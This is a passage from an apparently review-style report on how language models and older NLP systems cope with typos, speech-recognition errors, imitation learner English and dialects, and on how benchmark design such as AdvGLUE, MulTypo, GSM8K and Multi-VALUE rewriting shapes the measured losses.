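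Some of the performance loss from speech recognition was unavoidable. Ravichander and colleagues examined 50 questions that BERT answered correctly before transcription but not after. The recogniser had made 28% of them meaningless, so a person would presumably have failed too. Another 14% differed from the original only in punctuation. Removing punctuation from clean questions lowered BERT's score by 5.1 points, although a missing question mark would confuse few readers.

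### Similar on clean text, far apart on noisy text

The clearest evidence that newer systems are more tolerant comes from translation. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, compared four kinds of system:

- OPUS, a family of small models that each translate one language into one other
- NLLB, a larger translation model that covers 202 languages
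- Tower, an LLM trained further to translate
- GPT-3.5, a general-purpose LLM from OpenAI

They altered between 10% and 100% of the words in the same sentences and scored the translations with COMET, a program trained to rate translation quality. They then fitted a straight line to each system's results:

points lost ≈ slope × share of words altered

The slope is therefore the estimated loss if every word contained an error. For English to French, the results were:

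| System | Parameters | Clean score | Loss with a swap in every word | Loss with a wrong key in every word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 0.23 billion | 87.7 | 71.0 | 73.4 |
| NLLB | 3.3 billion | 88.1 | 21.8 | 25.1 |
| Tower | 7 billion | 88.8 | 18.7 | 27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | Not disclosed | 88.8 | 4.5 | 8.2 |

According to the line, OPUS would lose about 7 points and GPT-3.5 less than half a point if a tenth of the words contained a swap. Unlike with ELMo and RoBERTa, differences in starting score can't explain this gap, because the four systems had almost the same score on clean text.

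The same pattern appeared in real social-media text, though the differences were smaller. Peters and Martins translated posts, mostly from Twitter, both as written and after people had normalised them. For English to German, translating the original instead of the normalised version lowered the estimated quality by 6.5 points with OPUS, 2.7 with NLLB, 1.7 with Tower and 1.2 with GPT-3.5. The systems ranked in the same order in the other three language directions. A program estimated the quality without comparing the output to a human translation, so these figures are less reliable than the ones in the table.

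Part of the newer systems' advantage on social media has little to do with spelling. In one set of Reddit posts, only about 2% of the English words were misspelt, yet GPT-3.5 scored 3.8 points higher than OPUS when translating into French. Fine-tuning OPUS on similar posts closed about half of that gap. The style and topics of Reddit, as well as its typos, seem to have lowered OPUS's score.

Users may find the newer systems' failures harder to notice. In French-to-English translation, NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept writing fluent English as the noise increased and their translations became less accurate. In 2017, Nematus copied many of the scrambled German words into its English output, which made the failure obvious.

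### Tests designed to fool older models

*Adversarial GLUE* (2021), usually called AdvGLUE, is a collection of worst-case noisy text based on GLUE, a set of tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing. It includes an automatically generated item only if the item caused errors in versions of both BERT and RoBERTa and at least four out of five people still chose the original answer.

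On the items with typos, BERT scored 32%, RoBERTa 57%, T5 68% and DeBERTa 75%, while people scored about 90%. All four models were fine-tuned and date from 2018 to 2020. The way the items were chosen put BERT and RoBERTa at a disadvantage, so the ranking is not good evidence of steady progress. The test consists largely of questions that a model similar to BERT had already answered wrongly, which is why BERT scored below the nearly 50% expected from guessing.

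*DecodingTrust* (2023) ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on AdvGLUE and compared them with the best fine-tuned model on its public leaderboard. To judge this comparison, it helps to allow for guessing and for different starting scores. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, do this by calculating how much of its advantage over guessing a model keeps:

R = 100 × (noisy score − chance score) ÷ (clean score − chance score)

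An R of 100 means that the noise did no harm, and an R of 0 means that the model might as well guess. The table applies this formula to the average AdvGLUE scores, for which the chance score is about 44%:

| Model | Clean accuracy | AdvGLUE accuracy | Drop (points) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model | 92.7 | 65.8 | 26.9 | 44 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.1 | 67.4 | 11.8 | 66 |
| GPT-4 | 88.3 | 78.4 | 9.9 | 77 |

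GPT-3.5's accuracy drops much less than the fine-tuned model's, but the two get almost the same share of answers right on noisy text. GPT-4 is clearly better than both on noisy text, although the fine-tuned model is still better on clean text. The noisy-text results are averages over every kind of attack in AdvGLUE, including distracting sentences. On the typo items alone, GPT-4 got 9% wrong and GPT-3.5 got 20%.

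The test also favored GPT-4 because its items had been chosen to fool older models. *DecodingTrust* created new items by attacking three open chat models from 2023, and GPT-4 got between 28% and 35% of the typo items wrong. The attacks may have changed the meaning of some items, as automatic attacks often do. A fair comparison would still need attacks aimed at each model separately. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also old by now, so these error rates are weak evidence about current models.

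### Small models that still win at labelling

A small fine-tuned model can still beat a much larger LLM at marking names and other phrases in a text. In *Inference Gap in Domain Expertise and Machine Intelligence in Named Entity Recognition*, Dey, Powell and colleagues (2025) tested models on Reddit posts about opioid use. The models had to find phrases that described a social consequence, such as "lost my job", or a clinical one, such as "depressed". DeBERTa, fine-tuned on about 1,000 posts, had an F1 of 0.61, while GPT-4o, given instructions and three similar examples with each post, had 0.44. The test contained only 278 posts and the margins of error overlapped, so the true gap could be much smaller.

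This experiment doesn't show whether informal language caused the gap, because it had no clean version of the posts for comparison. Large gaps also appear in tests that weren't designed to measure noise. In *BERT-based Models vs. Large Language Models for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition* (2026), small models fine-tuned on Marathi, an Indian language, reached an F1 of 0.91, while Google's Gemini reached about 0.70 with instructions alone.

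The advantage seems to come more from fine-tuning than from the type of model. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (Zhan, Wang and Huang, 2026) found that fine-tuned open LLMs did about as well as traditional recognisers on four standard datasets, and better than LLMs given only examples in the prompt. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, 2026), all eight fine-tuned LLMs with at least 13 billion parameters beat both BERT-based systems on medical case reports, provided the LLMs were allowed long enough answers.

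These four studies show which systems label text better, but none measured how much performance each system loses because of noise. To compare those losses directly, researchers could fine-tune a small recogniser and an LLM on the same examples, then run both on the same tweets before and after normalisation. They could also include one of the news-trained taggers from 2011, so that the 17-point loss those taggers showed on tweets could be compared with the newer results.

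### Size, training text and instructions

Newer systems differ from older ones in several ways, which makes it hard to say what made them more tolerant. Size can't be the whole explanation, although the larger Gemma models described earlier did lose a smaller share of their score to typos. Peters and Martins also tested two multilingual translation models of similar size, M2M with 1.2 billion parameters and a version of NLLB with 1.3 billion. M2M lost nearly as much to swapped letters as the much smaller OPUS, while this NLLB did about as well as the version with 3.3 billion.

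Tokenisers don't seem to explain the difference either. With a wrong key pressed in every word, GPT-3.5's tokeniser split English words into an average of 2.23 pieces and NLLB's into 2.20, yet GPT-3.5 lost only a third as much quality as NLLB when translating into French.

The training text is a more promising explanation. None of the open models that Peters and Martins tested used a technique designed for robustness, so any tolerance must have come from ordinary training. That training includes misspelt web text, and Belinkov and Bisk had already shown that a character-based system could learn to handle several kinds of noise when trained on them. RoBERTa's results only partly fit this idea. It was trained on more text than BERT and lost less performance in Ravichander and colleagues' tests, but it lost slightly more in Moradi and Samwald's. A proper test would be to train two otherwise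 identical models, one on ordinary web text and one on the same text with the misspellings corrected.

Training a model to follow instructions also improves its scores on noisy text, but this may not be because it reads misspelt words any better. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested ten models on AdvGLUE without fine-tuning them on each task. BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, got an average of 58% wrong across five tasks, slightly worse than guessing. Flan-T5, an instruction-trained model with 11 billion parameters, got 51% wrong, and ChatGPT got 30% wrong. The paper doesn't report scores on the clean versions of the questions. A model that doesn't understand what a question asks for will do badly with or without typos, so BLOOM may have failed because of the task format. The test was also small, with between 78 and 148 questions per task.

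The format can hold back older models in the same way. Wang and colleagues tested a version of DeBERTa trained on a related task, and it got only 40% right when deciding whether one passage supports another. In *Adversarial GLUE*, a DeBERTa model fine-tuned for that exact task got 79% right on different items from the same collection.

### Did the models remember the answers?

GLUE has been public since 2018, so an LLM's training data may include the clean questions. The LLM could then answer the versions with typos by recalling the clean ones, and look more robust than it is.

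Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for this effect in eight LLMs, using text with missing or shuffled words instead of typos. For the four open models, they compared questions whose source text appears in a public collection of training data with questions whose source text does not. Only 7 of 80 comparisons showed a clear difference, and those differences went in both directions. This is evidence against memorisation as the main explanation, but it may not apply to typos, because a question with one typo is easier to recognise than one with no nouns.

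A small drop in score on noisy text can also mean that the noise left an easy clue in place, not that the model understood the text. In MNLI, one of the GLUE tasks, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the sentences often used words like "not" in contradictions, so a model can guess the answer from such a word even if it can't understand the rest. When the researchers removed all the nouns, the systems that answered directly kept between 36% and 72% of their advantage over guessing on MNLI. On ANLI, a similar test whose writers had tried to fool strong models, they kept only 14% to 29%.

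Newer models had no advantage in this experiment. RoBERTa, from 2019, kept the 72%, while the LLMs that answered directly kept between 36% and 70%. Size also made little difference. Two OLMo models trained on the same text kept 68% with 7 billion parameters and 70% with 32 billion. RoBERTa had been fine-tuned on MNLI and had probably learned that dataset's clues especially well. The result may also reflect that LLMs have mainly become better at recovering words from damaged spellings, which doesn't help when the words are missing.

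## Typing errors and second-language English: what recent models lose

Recent language models usually lose little accuracy when people make typing errors at an ordinary rate, except in maths and in tasks that depend on exact letters. They lose much more when a program rewrites questions to imitate a beginner's English. But part of each loss occurs because the altered question no longer contains the information a reader would need to answer it.

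### How MulTypo makes a typo

Two of the main studies of typos use MulTypo, the generator built by Zhao and colleagues. It multiplies a chosen typo rate by the number of words in the text, so at a rate of 0.1 it makes about 10 typos per 100 words. For each typo, it goes through these steps:

1. It picks a word at random, with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length. A nine-letter word is therefore 1.5 times as likely to get a typo as a four-letter word. The program skips one-letter words and numbers, including number words such as "three".
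2. It picks a position in the word. The first letter has no chance, and the weight rises steadily from 0.1 for the second letter to 0.2 for the last. In "phone", the chances are 17% for "h", 22% for "o", 28% for "n" and 33% for "e".
3. It picks a kind of typo. Replacement, deletion and swapping have a probability of 28.25% each, and insertion has 15.25%.
4. It makes the change if the keyboard allows it. A replacement has to come from the key immediately to the left or right, and a swap has to involve both hands. "Phone" can become "phoen", because typists use different hands for "n" and "e", but not "pohne". If the change isn't allowed, the program tries another kind of typo on the same word.
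5. It halves the word's weight, so the next typo will probably fall elsewhere.

Because a word can get two typos, fewer than 70% of words usually contain one at a rate of 0.7.

Zhao and colleagues had at least 15 people per language judge 30 sentences, half with MulTypo's typos and half with typos from the simple generator mentioned earlier. In 11 of 12 languages, judges found more of MulTypo's sentences natural than the simple generator's. The exception was Arabic, where on average they found 6.0 of MulTypo's 15 sentences natural and 6.6 of the simple generator's. More than half of the judges for Armenian, Bengali and Georgian had only a basic knowledge of the language, so those results are weaker evidence. In every language, sentences looked less natural as the typo rate rose, which is a reason to give more weight to results at a rate of 0.1 than at 0.7.

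### Small losses in inference, large ones in maths

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The tasks were translation, reading comprehension, general knowledge, school maths and natural language inference (as in MNLI). They added typos to the questions and worked examples, but not the instructions.

Inference scores fell least. The Qwen models' scores hardly changed at a typo rate of 0.1, and even the OLMo models, which were trained mainly on English text, lost less than 10 points at 0.7. In maths, the Qwen models' average fell from about 40 to about 27 at the highest rate. Their scores on AIME, a set of much harder competition problems, also fell as typos increased.

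The tasks themselves partly explain the contrast. Guessing gets about a third of inference questions right but almost no maths problems. An inference question may also depend on only a few words, whereas solving a maths problem usually requires working out how every quantity relates to the others.

Training models to follow instructions raised their scores but didn't make them more robust. The instruction-trained Gemma models' maths scores fell from about 48 to about 33 at a rate of 0.4. Zhao and colleagues found that instruction-trained models often lost at least as many points as the versions without this training. However, a model with a higher clean score has more points to lose, so this doesn't prove that instruction training makes a model worse at reading typos. Adding more worked examples to the prompt didn't narrow the gap between clean and noisy scores either.

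### Does size help?

The paper's introduction states that model size does not guarantee robustness, but a later section concludes that larger models are more robust. The results at a rate of 0.1 fit the later conclusion better. The table adds the other two families to the earlier Gemma figures, showing the relative drop followed by the approximate points lost in brackets.

| Family (billions of parameters) | Small | Medium | Large |
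|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (1, 4, 12) | 9.9% (2.4) | 5.7% (2.9) | 3.7% (2.3) |
| OLMo (1, 7, 13) | 9.5% (1.7) | 7.9% (2.5) | 4.3% (1.7) |
| Qwen (1.7, 4, 8) | 5.7% (1.7) | 8.2% (4.0) | 5.7% (2.9) |

In two of the three families, the relative drop shrinks steadily as models get larger. Qwen is the exception, but its largest model is less than five times the size of its smallest, compared with at least twelve times in the other families. The small models' losses are probably also understated, because several tasks are multiple-choice and allow guessing. The drop in points, however, is not clearly smaller for the large models.

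Size is a much poorer guide to robustness when comparing models from different sources. Ganesh and colleagues found that typos lowered the scores of 28 reasonably accurate models by 1.3 to 26 points when the models had to recognise what a user wanted. Qwen2-7B-Instruct lost nearly nine times as much as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although both are about the same size and come from the same company. (Putting everything in lower case had no measurable effect on any of the 28, whereas it had nearly disabled an older entity recogniser.) *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear link between size and robustness across several models and tests. Some small models scored slightly higher with typos, though this may be chance.

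Typos can change which model looks best, because they affect some models more than others. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) put a typo in every second, third or fourth word of legal questions, and all three models it tested did worse, but by different amounts. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary, and few people make typos that often.

### Which languages suffer most

The relative drops at a rate of 0.1 also vary by language:

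| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.0% gain | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| Greek | 0.2% gain | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are most robust in English and other widely used languages with the Latin alphabet. That holds for Gemma and largely for OLMo, but the Qwen models' scores fell less in four languages, including Arabic and Russian, than in English. Gemma scored higher in English with typos than without. The typos can't really have helped, so differences of two or three percentage points may be chance. The averages also cover different tasks in different languages. Greek, for example, had no maths questions, which probably makes the models look more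 robust in Greek than they are.

Typos in the source text did less harm when the models translated from English than when they translated into it. This is another sign that models cope better with misspelt English than with misspelt text in most other languages.

MulTypo doesn't cover Chinese, because people usually type Chinese by entering the sound of a word and choosing characters from a list. A slip then tends to produce a valid but wrong character. Japanese typists also choose characters from a list, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) studies the resulting mistakes.

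### Typos and learner grammar together

People who write in a second language also make typing errors, but most studies test only one of these at a time. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, tested both. ESL stands for English as a second language. They prepared four versions of each question:

- the original
- a version rewritten in imitation learner English
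- the original with typos from MulTypo
- the rewritten version with typos added afterwards

A program called Trans-EnV did the rewriting. It simplifies sentences, changes word order and word choice, drops articles, and breaks subject-verb agreement. "How many apples does Ana have left?" might become "How many apple Ana have left?" (an invented example). Its rules vary with the writer's first language. Liu and colleagues set it to imitate beginners with eight first languages: Arabic, French, German, Japanese, Mandarin, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish.

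No learner wrote these sentences, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating the results as facts about speakers of the eight languages. Typing errors are also only some of the misspellings learners make. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) combines simplified phrases with spelling errors to model the writing of less proficient users, and imitates misspellings based on how a word sounds.

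The tests used four models and six benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks have fixed answers: MMLU tests general knowledge, GSM8K consists of school maths problems, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. On GSM8K, the models got these percentages right:

| Model | No typos | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.4 | Rate 0.7 | Rewritten, no typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8 | 95.5 | 94.3 | 91.0 | 71.7–87.4 |
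| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5 | 94.1 | 92.2 | 88.9 | 69.6–85.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.2 | 85.1 | 79.0 | 68.1 | 60.2–75.1 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 76.9 | 74.2 | 69.2 | 58.1 | 52.7–65.5 |

The last column gives the range across the eight first languages. The French version did the least damage to all four models, and the Arabic, Portuguese and Spanish versions did the most.

At a typo rate of 0.1, the closest to ordinary typing, no model lost more than three points. At 0.7, the two smaller models lost about 19 points and the two larger ones about 6. GPT-5.2 lost more points when a program rewrote the text as second-language English than it did with the heaviest typos, whichever first language the program imitated.

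Some of these losses may come from the test's rules. The test limited answers to 100 tokens and counted any answer the scoring program couldn't read as wrong. A model that needed more space to work out a garbled question could therefore fail even if it eventually understood the question.

### Do the two kinds of damage add up?

Liu and colleagues measure how the effects combine with an interaction score:

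δ = (loss from rewriting + loss from typos) − loss from both together

Take GPT-5.2 on GSM8K with the Arabic rules and a typo rate of 0.7. Rewriting alone lowers its score from 96.8 to 71.7, a loss of 25.1 points. Typos alone lower it to 91.0, a loss of 5.8. With both, it scores 64.6, a loss of 32.2. So:

δ = (25.1 + 5.8) − 32.2 = −1.3

The negative score means that the combination caused a slightly larger loss than the two separate losses added together. The typos caused a loss of 5.8 points in the original English and 7.1 in the rewritten English, and δ is the difference between the two.

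On GSM8K, δ averaged almost zero, so the combined loss was about the sum of the two separate losses. On MMLU and HellaSwag, it was somewhat smaller than the sum. The biggest gap was for LLaMA on MMLU, at about 11 points. This may only mean that LLaMA's score was already close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The other three benchmarks have no single right answer. In MT-Bench, a language model scores replies in a conversation from 0 to 5. In AlpacaFarm, a language model compares each reply with a reference reply, and the score is the share of comparisons won, with ties counting half. In IFEval, a program checks whether the reply obeys explicit instructions. The table shows the loss from rewriting followed by the loss from typos at 0.7, in percentage points for IFEval and AlpacaFarm:

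| Model | MT-Bench | IFEval | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.47 / 0.22 | 14.1 / 25.5 | 6.4 / 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.6 / 19.2 | 9.4 / 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.29 / 0.52 | 6.5 / 13.3 | 5.4 / 5.3 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.30 / 0.47 | 5.8 / 18.3 | 9.6 / 11.5 |

The MT-Bench and AlpacaFarm figures depend on automatic judges that often disagreed with people. In AlpacaFarm, the judge and the human raters agreed in 72% of 96 comparisons. In MT-Bench, their scores differed by an average of 0.9 points, more than any loss in the table. Errors in both directions partly cancel out in an average, but small differences between models on MT-Bench still mean little.

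Heavy typos lowered GPT-5.2's score by less than one point on AlpacaFarm and by more than 25 points on IFEval. A model can apparently write a good reply to a badly typed request and still miss the request's exact requirements.

### How much of the loss is missing information?

Liu and colleagues estimated how often the alterations had removed something essential. Two members of their team compared altered prompts with the originals, and a third settled disagreements. They judged that a prompt had kept its core content if it still had both its overall meaning and the information needed for the task.

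| Alteration | Prompts that kept their core content |
|---|---|
| Typos at 0.1 | 88.3% |
| Typos at 0.4 | 76.7% |
| Typos at 0.7 | 63.3% |
| Rewriting, depending on first language | 60.0–73.3% |

By this count, even the mildest set of rewriting rules damaged the task in more than a quarter of prompts. GPT-5.2 lost between 9 and 25 points on rewritten maths questions, a drop small enough that missing information could in principle account for all of it.

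The GSM8K scores are indirect evidence that much of the loss came from rewriting that made questions unanswerable. Averaged over the eight first languages, scores fell after rewriting by 19.6 points for GPT-5.2, 20.2 for DeepSeek, 21.5 for Qwen and 19.4 for LLaMA. If the models had mainly struggled to understand bad grammar, the stronger ones should have lost much less, as they did with heavy typos. Unanswerable questions would lower every model's score by a similar amount.

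As a rough illustration, if rewriting made a fifth of the questions unanswerable and GPT-5.2 had no trouble with the rest, it would lose about 19 points. LLaMA, which gets fewer questions right to begin with, would lose about 15 for the same reason, leaving only about 4 points of its loss to its own difficulty with the grammar. The real split could be different, since the models might also share a weakness in reading such text.

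The human check on typos seems too strict to explain the scores. At a typo rate of 0.7, the raters found that more than a third of prompts had lost core content, yet GPT-5.2 kept 94% of its maths score. One reason may be that MulTypo doesn't change numbers, so maths questions keep their most important information. The raters also judged prompts from all six benchmarks, and assessed whether information had survived without trying to answer the questions.

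The sample was also small, with only 45 original prompts, 10 from each benchmark with fixed answers and 5 from each of the others. The 63.3% figure has a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way from sampling alone. Liu and colleagues also checked prompts that were both rewritten and given typos, based on 12 originals. At a typo rate of 0.1, 91.7% of these kept their core content, a higher share than for any group of rewritten prompts without typos. Typos can't restore lost information, so the difference must come from which prompts were checked or how the raters judged them.

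A better test would have people answer the altered questions, then score the models only on those that people could still answer. Liu and colleagues similarly recommend repeating the analysis using only prompts that still convey the original task.

### Typos in numbers

Numbers matter so much in maths that sparing them can change the result. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, changed one character in 10% of the words and did not protect numbers. These are their results on GSM8K, as percentages of correct answers:

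| Model | Clean | Wrong key | Two characters swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 39.7 | 27.6 | 20.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8 | 51.8 | 42.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4 | 72.9 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5 | 70.6 | 56.9 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 81 | 67 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 97 | 93 | 82 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 96 | 87 | 73 |

GPT-5.4 without reasoning lost 15 points to swapped characters, whereas GPT-5.2 lost 1.3 points to MulTypo's typos at a similar typo rate. Damaged numbers probably explain much of the gap, though the two studies also differ in other ways. Zhu and colleagues looked at questions that four open models had answered correctly before characters were swapped. When a swap changed a number, 77% of the answers became wrong, compared with 33% when it didn't. Once they controlled for whether a number had changed, the share of damaged tokens no longer predicted which answers would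 become wrong.

These typos change the meaning of the question, although Zhu and colleagues describe their typos as preserving it. If "48 apples" becomes "84 apples", the question is still clear but has a different answer, and the test counts a correct answer to the new question as a mistake. As the paper notes, the original number can't be recovered from the altered text.

The 33% figure is better evidence of a real weakness, since a person can usually read a word with two letters swapped. Another experiment added irrelevant sentences to maths problems. Swapping letters in the relevant part lowered the four open models' scores by 21 points, compared with 2.5 points when the swaps were in an equally long irrelevant part. Adding words such as "um" and "you know" made almost no difference in any of the tests, so longer prompts weren't the problem.

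A larger model did better here too. The 70-billion-parameter Llama lost 13 points to swapped characters, about half as much as the 8-billion-parameter version, and only about one point to wrong keys.

More surprisingly, wrong-key typos lowered GPT-5.4's scores more with its reasoning mode on. The average drop across four benchmarks was 14.7 points with reasoning and 9.3 without. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps, which would be an error cascade inside the model's own answer. But they tested GPT-5.4 on only 100 questions per benchmark, and in one test without reasoning it scored three points higher with typos than on clean text. The gap of about five points between the two modes could therefore be partly chance.

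### When the exact letters matter

Correcting a typo helps only if the writer didn't intend the spelling. Suppose an IFEval instruction asks for a reply that contains the word "budget", and a typo turns this into "budgte". The checking program still looks for "budget", so the model has to correct the word to pass. But if "budgte" were the name of a file, the model should copy it unchanged, and it can tell the two cases apart only from context.

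Liu and colleagues think damaged keywords may explain why all four models lost more to typos than to rewriting on IFEval. DeepSeek's results fit this explanation especially well, since it lost 19.2 points to typos and only 0.6 to rewriting. A required keyword can remain intact in an ungrammatical sentence, but a single wrong letter changes it. The same problem would arise with passwords, product codes, surnames and variable names in code. The surrounding text often gives few clues to their correct spelling, and a model that reads misspellings well may be more likely to "correct" an unusual one.

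### Worst-case typos and real ones

Typos chosen to cause errors do more harm than random ones. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, searched for typos that made models fail on maths, knowledge and reasoning questions. They collected the altered questions in a benchmark, R²ATA, so that other researchers could test new models on them. Many of the harmful edits were extra spaces, perhaps because several spaces in a row are rare in training text.

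Sperduti and Moreo distinguish tests that alter individual questions from tests that alter the prompt. PromptRobust, also from 2024, alters the prompt, and its changes include typos and rewording. Both benchmarks helped show that small changes could make language models fail, but they are now two years old.

Worst-case results are a poor guide to how ordinary typing errors affect a model. Suppose that a random typo has a 1% chance of making a model answer a question wrongly, and that a search can try 200 different typos. If the chances are independent, the search will find at least one harmful typo for 87% of questions (1 − 0.99^200). The model would then fail a worst-case test on most questions, although a user who made one typo would rarely be affected.

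Tests with real errors find small losses, at least on easier tasks. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* tested nine models with up to 13 billion parameters on misspellings from Wikipedia in six languages. The models lost an average of 2.3 to 4.3 points on inference, entity recognition and identifying what a user wants. The largest version of mT5 was the most robust. The average losses were close to the 1 to 4 points that older question-answering systems lost when volunteers retyped the questions.

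Zhao and colleagues' comparison of typo sources included maths, which neither of those tests did. At a typo rate of 0.1, their mid-sized Gemma model scored 53.3 with real misspellings and 53.8 with MulTypo's typos, so MulTypo seems a good substitute at that rate. At 0.7, the model scored 16.4 with real misspellings and 38.8 with MulTypo's. The typo rate in the volunteers' retyped questions was much closer to 0.1 than to 0.7.

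### Models from late 2026

GPT-5.4 is the most recent OpenAI model in these typo tests, and several stronger models have appeared since. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark that tests the newest models on 136 groups of questions that are easy for people. Each group has four versions of a question, which differ in names, clause order or layout, and sometimes in the correct answer. None of the changes involves spelling errors, so the benchmark measures whether models are consistent, not whether they can read noisy text.

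The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try. In 92.4% of the groups, it answered all four versions correctly four times each. The rewritten versions were, on average, about as hard as the originals. In most groups with a failure, only one version caused failures. If typos have a similar effect, a model could answer a question correctly with one typo and fail with another, and a test with a single random typo per question would miss this.

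Some of the benchmark's tasks, such as reversing or editing a string, depend on exact letters. They belong to a category that also includes arithmetic and sorting. GPT-6.2 Astra got every attempt right in 98.3% of that category's groups when it reasoned at length, but in only 57.2% when it reasoned briefly. On the string tasks alone, longer reasoning raised the same measure by an average of 26 points across all 18 models. Extra reasoning helps with tasks that depend on exact letters, even though it didn't seem to help GPT-5.4 with typos. Repeating the GPT-5.4 experiment on the newest models, with more questions and with the numbers left intact, would show whether reasoning still makes typos more harmful.

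## Dialects: what models understand and what they rewrite

A typo or a learner's mistake can destroy information, but anyone who knows a dialect can understand a sentence written in it, so if a model does worse on dialect, the fault should lie with the model. However, most tests use questions that a program or another model has rewritten into dialect, and the rewriting sometimes changes the question. The net loss is mostly a few points on simple questions but can be larger on reasoning problems. Models also tend to write standard English after a passage in dialect, even when they can understand the passage.

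### Grammar that invites misreading

African American English uses an unchanged "be" for things that happen regularly. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever give the example "he be walking to school" in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026). It means that he regularly walks to school, so it can be true while he is at home asleep. A reader who knows only standard English will probably think he is walking there now.

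The dialect also has negative concord, in which two or more negative words express a single negation. "He don't take no breaks" means he takes none. It would mean he takes some under the schoolbook rule that two negatives cancel out. The negative verb can also come first, as in "can't nobody tell you", which is a statement although its word order resembles that of a question.

Speakers can use "it" where standard English has "there", as in "it's some milk in the fridge". This is called existential "it", and a reader may waste effort looking for what "it" refers to.

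Singapore English has a passive built with "give", in which the person affected comes first, then "give", then the person who acts. "The boy give the teacher scold" (an invented example) means that the teacher scolded the boy. Someone who reads it as standard English with errors will think the boy scolded the teacher.

### Counting losses without gains

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi et al., 2025) measured how such grammar affects answers to multiple-choice questions. The questions came from MMLU, SciQ (science exam questions) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google). A program called Multi-VALUE rewrote them in six varieties of English, using grammatical rules from the eWAVE atlas. The answer options and any accompanying passages stayed in standard English. The three models tested were Gemma-2B, Mistral 7B and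 GPT-4o-mini, all small and now old.

The paper's main figures cover only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. For African American and Singapore English, it gives losses of 5 to 16 points on BoolQ and 7 to 20 on MMLU. (Its tables show slightly larger maximums, 16.7 and 21.6.) As with the typo test that kept only correctly answered items, this method can show losses but never gains. The two ways of counting are:

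loss among first-correct questions = (right → wrong) ÷ (right at first)

net loss = (right → wrong − wrong → right) ÷ (all altered questions)

The table shows the first figure followed by the second, in percentage points:

| Dialect and benchmark | Gemma-2B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English, BoolQ | 14.1 / 3.6 | 8.1 / 2.8 | 5.0 / 1.9 |
| African American English, MMLU | 15.6 / 0.1 gain | 7.7 / 1.8 | 7.7 / 2.3 |
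| Singapore English, BoolQ | 16.7 / 4.8 | 11.8 / 5.6 | 7.7 / 3.1 |
| Singapore English, MMLU | 21.6 / 0.0 | 10.1 / 2.8 | 11.2 / 2.8 |

On SciQ, no net loss was greater than 2.6 points. Counting only the right answers that became wrong can be misleading. When MMLU questions were reworded in African American English, about 600 of Gemma-2B's right answers became wrong, but about 600 of its wrong answers became right. The model scored only 34% to begin with, so many of its answers were probably close to guesses that any rewording could change.

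The net figures can also mislead, because they compare the altered questions with the full set of originals. For Chicano English on MMLU, the rules changed only 6,772 of 11,672 questions, and these were harder than average. GPT-4o-mini's score on those questions fell by only about one point when they were altered, while the net figure is a loss of 6.1 points.

Counting all questions or only those first answered correctly can reverse a conclusion. Pan and colleagues applied three rules of Singapore English to the same questions, separately and together. Over all the questions, the separate accuracy losses added up to 1.2 points and the combined loss was 2.0, so the rules seemed to reinforce one another. Among questions first answered correctly, the separate losses added up to 8.3 points, but the combined loss was only 5.8. An answer that changes easily might change under each of the three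 rules, and adding up the separate losses then counts it three times.

Existential "it", a missing "is" before a noun phrase, and "y'all" caused much of the drop in accuracy. Among questions the model first answered correctly, each rule accounted for at least 45% of the dialect's total effect on the questions that rule changed. The "y'all" rule isn't very realistic. Speakers use "y'all" mainly for more than one person, but the program also inserted it where "you" meant people in general, as in "can y'all drive with a beer in texas". GPT-4o-mini changed its answer to that question from no to yes.

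### Unfamiliar text isn't always harder

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens, it is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × sum of log P(each token | the tokens before it))

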